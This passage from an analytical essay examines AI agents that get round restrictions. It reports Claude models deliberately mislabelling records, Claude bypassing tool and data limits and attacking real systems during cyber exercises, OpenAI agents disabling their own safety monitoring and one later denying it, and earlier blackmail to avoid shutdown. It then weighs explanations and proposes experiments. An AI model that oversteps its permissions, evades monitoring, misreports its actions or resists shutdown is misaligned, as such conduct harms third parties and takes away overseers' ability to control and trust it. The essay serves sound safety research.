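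Lynch and colleagues then let the models decline to give a label. Claude models mostly declined, but they still gave the wrong label in 4.4% to 26.7% of cases, depending on the model. When the consequence was reversed, they gave the wrong label in at most 3.3% of cases. A model that gave wrong labels only because both options were bad could have declined every time.

Nobody had asked the models to protect refusals, so in that sense the goal was their own. But it was not alien, because Anthropic trains Claude to care about such things, and a conscientious character might well bend a rule for the same reason. Models from other companies mislabelled far fewer records, between 1.1% and 14.4%, although the researchers had picked cases that Claude models tend to find morally important. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels from 85.6% to 6.7%, mostly because the model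 then refused to label the records at all.

The longer scenarios are weaker evidence because the researchers kept revising them until they produced failures in particular models. The models may also have suspected they were being tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned a possible test in 12 of its 20 runs at the AI company. It secretly interfered in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so suspicion of a test doesn't clearly account for the sabotage, but 20 runs are too few to rule that out.

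### Workarounds outside the staged tests

In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed cases in which nobody had tried to tempt the models. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) described Claude bypassing restrictions on data and on its own tools, and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal effects on the outside world.

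Anthropic classed most of the failures as "persistence", according to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report (2026). In these cases, when Claude could not finish a task as instructed, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic thought that stating more clearly what was allowed might have prevented some of the failures, but noted that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day.

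Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model had been told to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out, and submitting a tip is an obvious example task for a page that invites them. It did what it was asked but failed to consider the police officers who would read the tip.

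OpenAI's cases are harder to interpret. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company's agents weakened its safety monitoring while working on other tasks, and that one later denied it. The agents had treated routine instructions as permission. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that the agents were doing internal coding work and that OpenAI did not count the incidents among its most severe.

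Later that month, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covered a security exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. If runs are scored only on whether they stayed within scope, the error incoherence is 34/43, or 79%, so by that measure these failures were mostly noise.

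Within a single run, such failures can look far from random. In September, Anthropic had published an assessment of four earlier incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and the models kept trying to solve the assigned exercise throughout. Anthropic found no sign that they had any other goal or tried to evade oversight.

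The company then reran the models from various points in these records, sometimes after editing the evidence in front of them. The results differed from model to model:

- Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise included it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.
- Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Clearer signs that they were real made it more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
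- An internal research model had stopped its attack on realising that the target was real. In most of the reruns it carried on, so stopping may have been luck.

Mythos 5 shows that predicting a model's actions from its stated beliefs can mislead. Anthropic first concluded that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, and later regretted relying so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the task history were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system. The goal of finishing the exercise predicted the model's actions better than what it said about its environment.

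### Four explanations

These workarounds have at least four possible explanations. More than one could apply, but each leads to a different prediction about what an agent will do next.

| Explanation | What it leads one to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is pursuing the task it was given | Workarounds when the permitted route fails | It breaks a restriction that was not in its way |
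| It has a goal of its own | The same unrequested outcome in unrelated tasks | It acts the same way when this no longer serves the goal |
| It is playing a character in keeping with a story | Behaviour that changes with the tone of the situation | It acts the same way when the same facts come in a dull form |
| Training has made persistence a habit | Persistence even when it achieves nothing | It stops once the task no longer matters |

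The earlier break-ins and most of the October cases fit the idea that the model was pursuing its assigned task. The behavior of OpenAI's agents fits it only if the monitoring was interfering with their work, or if they had reason to think it was. The mislabelled records don't fit, because the assigned task was to label them correctly. A goal of the model's own explains the mislabelling better.

The story explanation has some support from older tests, in which Claude blackmailed a fictional user to avoid being shut down. Anthropic now believes that this behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Emergent misalignment also suggests that models can take on a villain's role. Some of the scenarios that Lynch and colleagues used read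 like thrillers, with a cover-up, a sudden resignation and a vanishing folder. But it is hard to see how imitating a story would lead a model to get round a limit on a tool for fetching webpages.

So far, "persistence" mostly describes what happened. It would help explain the behavior if researchers could trace it to training. Anthropic investigated the origin of a related tendency in Mythos 5, which was to interpret evidence in whatever way let it continue. Examples appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as that training went on, which suggests that the training was not directly rewarding the tendency. Adding exercises designed to teach good conduct reduced it. Neither result establishes where the persistence came from.

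### Chimpanzees and language models

Some researchers think this whole discussion relies too much on the language of minds. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues argued in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that research on AI "scheming" was repeating the mistakes of 1970s attempts to teach apes human language. In their view, the ape research relied on anecdotes, lacked a clear theory, and was too quick to attribute human traits to the animals. For instance, the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. She could have been inventing a name for the swan, or signing separately for the water and the bird.

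They made a similar complaint about AI researchers, who would publish a striking transcript, describe what the model "wanted" or "pretended", and leave out the comparison that might have supported a simpler explanation. The same objection could be made to news coverage. The headline of Zorz (2026), *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, describes the agents as persuading themselves, but the summary below it says the cause is still unknown.

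The objection is weaker against the best of the 2026 tests. Lynch and colleagues counted how often each behaviour occurred, and their labelling experiment included the kind of comparison Summerfield and colleagues wanted. One can also report its result without referring to mental states, by saying that the label depended on its effect as described in the prompt. Saying that the model wanted to protect refusals adds to this account only if it leads to further correct predictions, such as that the model would also edit a training file to protect them. The objection still applies fully to single incidents such as the agent's denial at OpenAI.

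We can call that denial a lie only if we know what information the agent had and what it was trying to achieve. As discussed earlier, both are harder to infer for a language model than for an animal. The agent may have been protecting itself or trying to sound like a reliable colleague. It may also have lost track of what it had done many steps earlier, or just produced the answer that usually follows such a question.

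This makes it hard to test lie detectors for AI. Researchers can check a detector only against cases they can already label with confidence as deceptive or honest, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that such cases are lacking.

### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose an agent has to collect 500 prices from a website that allows 100 page views a day, and it sometimes gets around the limit. Researchers could change one thing at a time and see how often it still does.

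They could first tell it that the prices are not needed until next week. An agent that only wants to complete the task can wait, but one that habitually pushes on may not. They could then cancel the task halfway through. If the agent keeps collecting prices anyway, the user's request no longer explains its behaviour. To test the story explanation, they could present the same facts once as a dry form and once as a tense exchange with a villainous website owner. They could also add a restriction that doesn't affect the work, such as a program that records what the agent does. If the agent disabled the recorder, that would be hard to explain as an attempt to complete the task. If agents did this across many unrelated jobs, and stopped when told that nobody would read the recordings, a goal of avoiding oversight would become a serious possibility.

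Each version would need many runs. Nine failures in 43 runs are compatible with a true failure rate from about 11% to 35%, so an experiment of that size could easily miss a change that halved the rate.

The researchers should also check for simple forgetting. One reader of the Hot Mess study suggested that many failures on long tasks happen because an early instruction loses its influence after thousands of words of other work. The researchers can test this by repeating the instruction just before the agent decides. If the agent then respects the 100-page limit, it had probably lost track of it, and they don't need a wrong goal, a villain's role or a stubborn habit to explain the failure.
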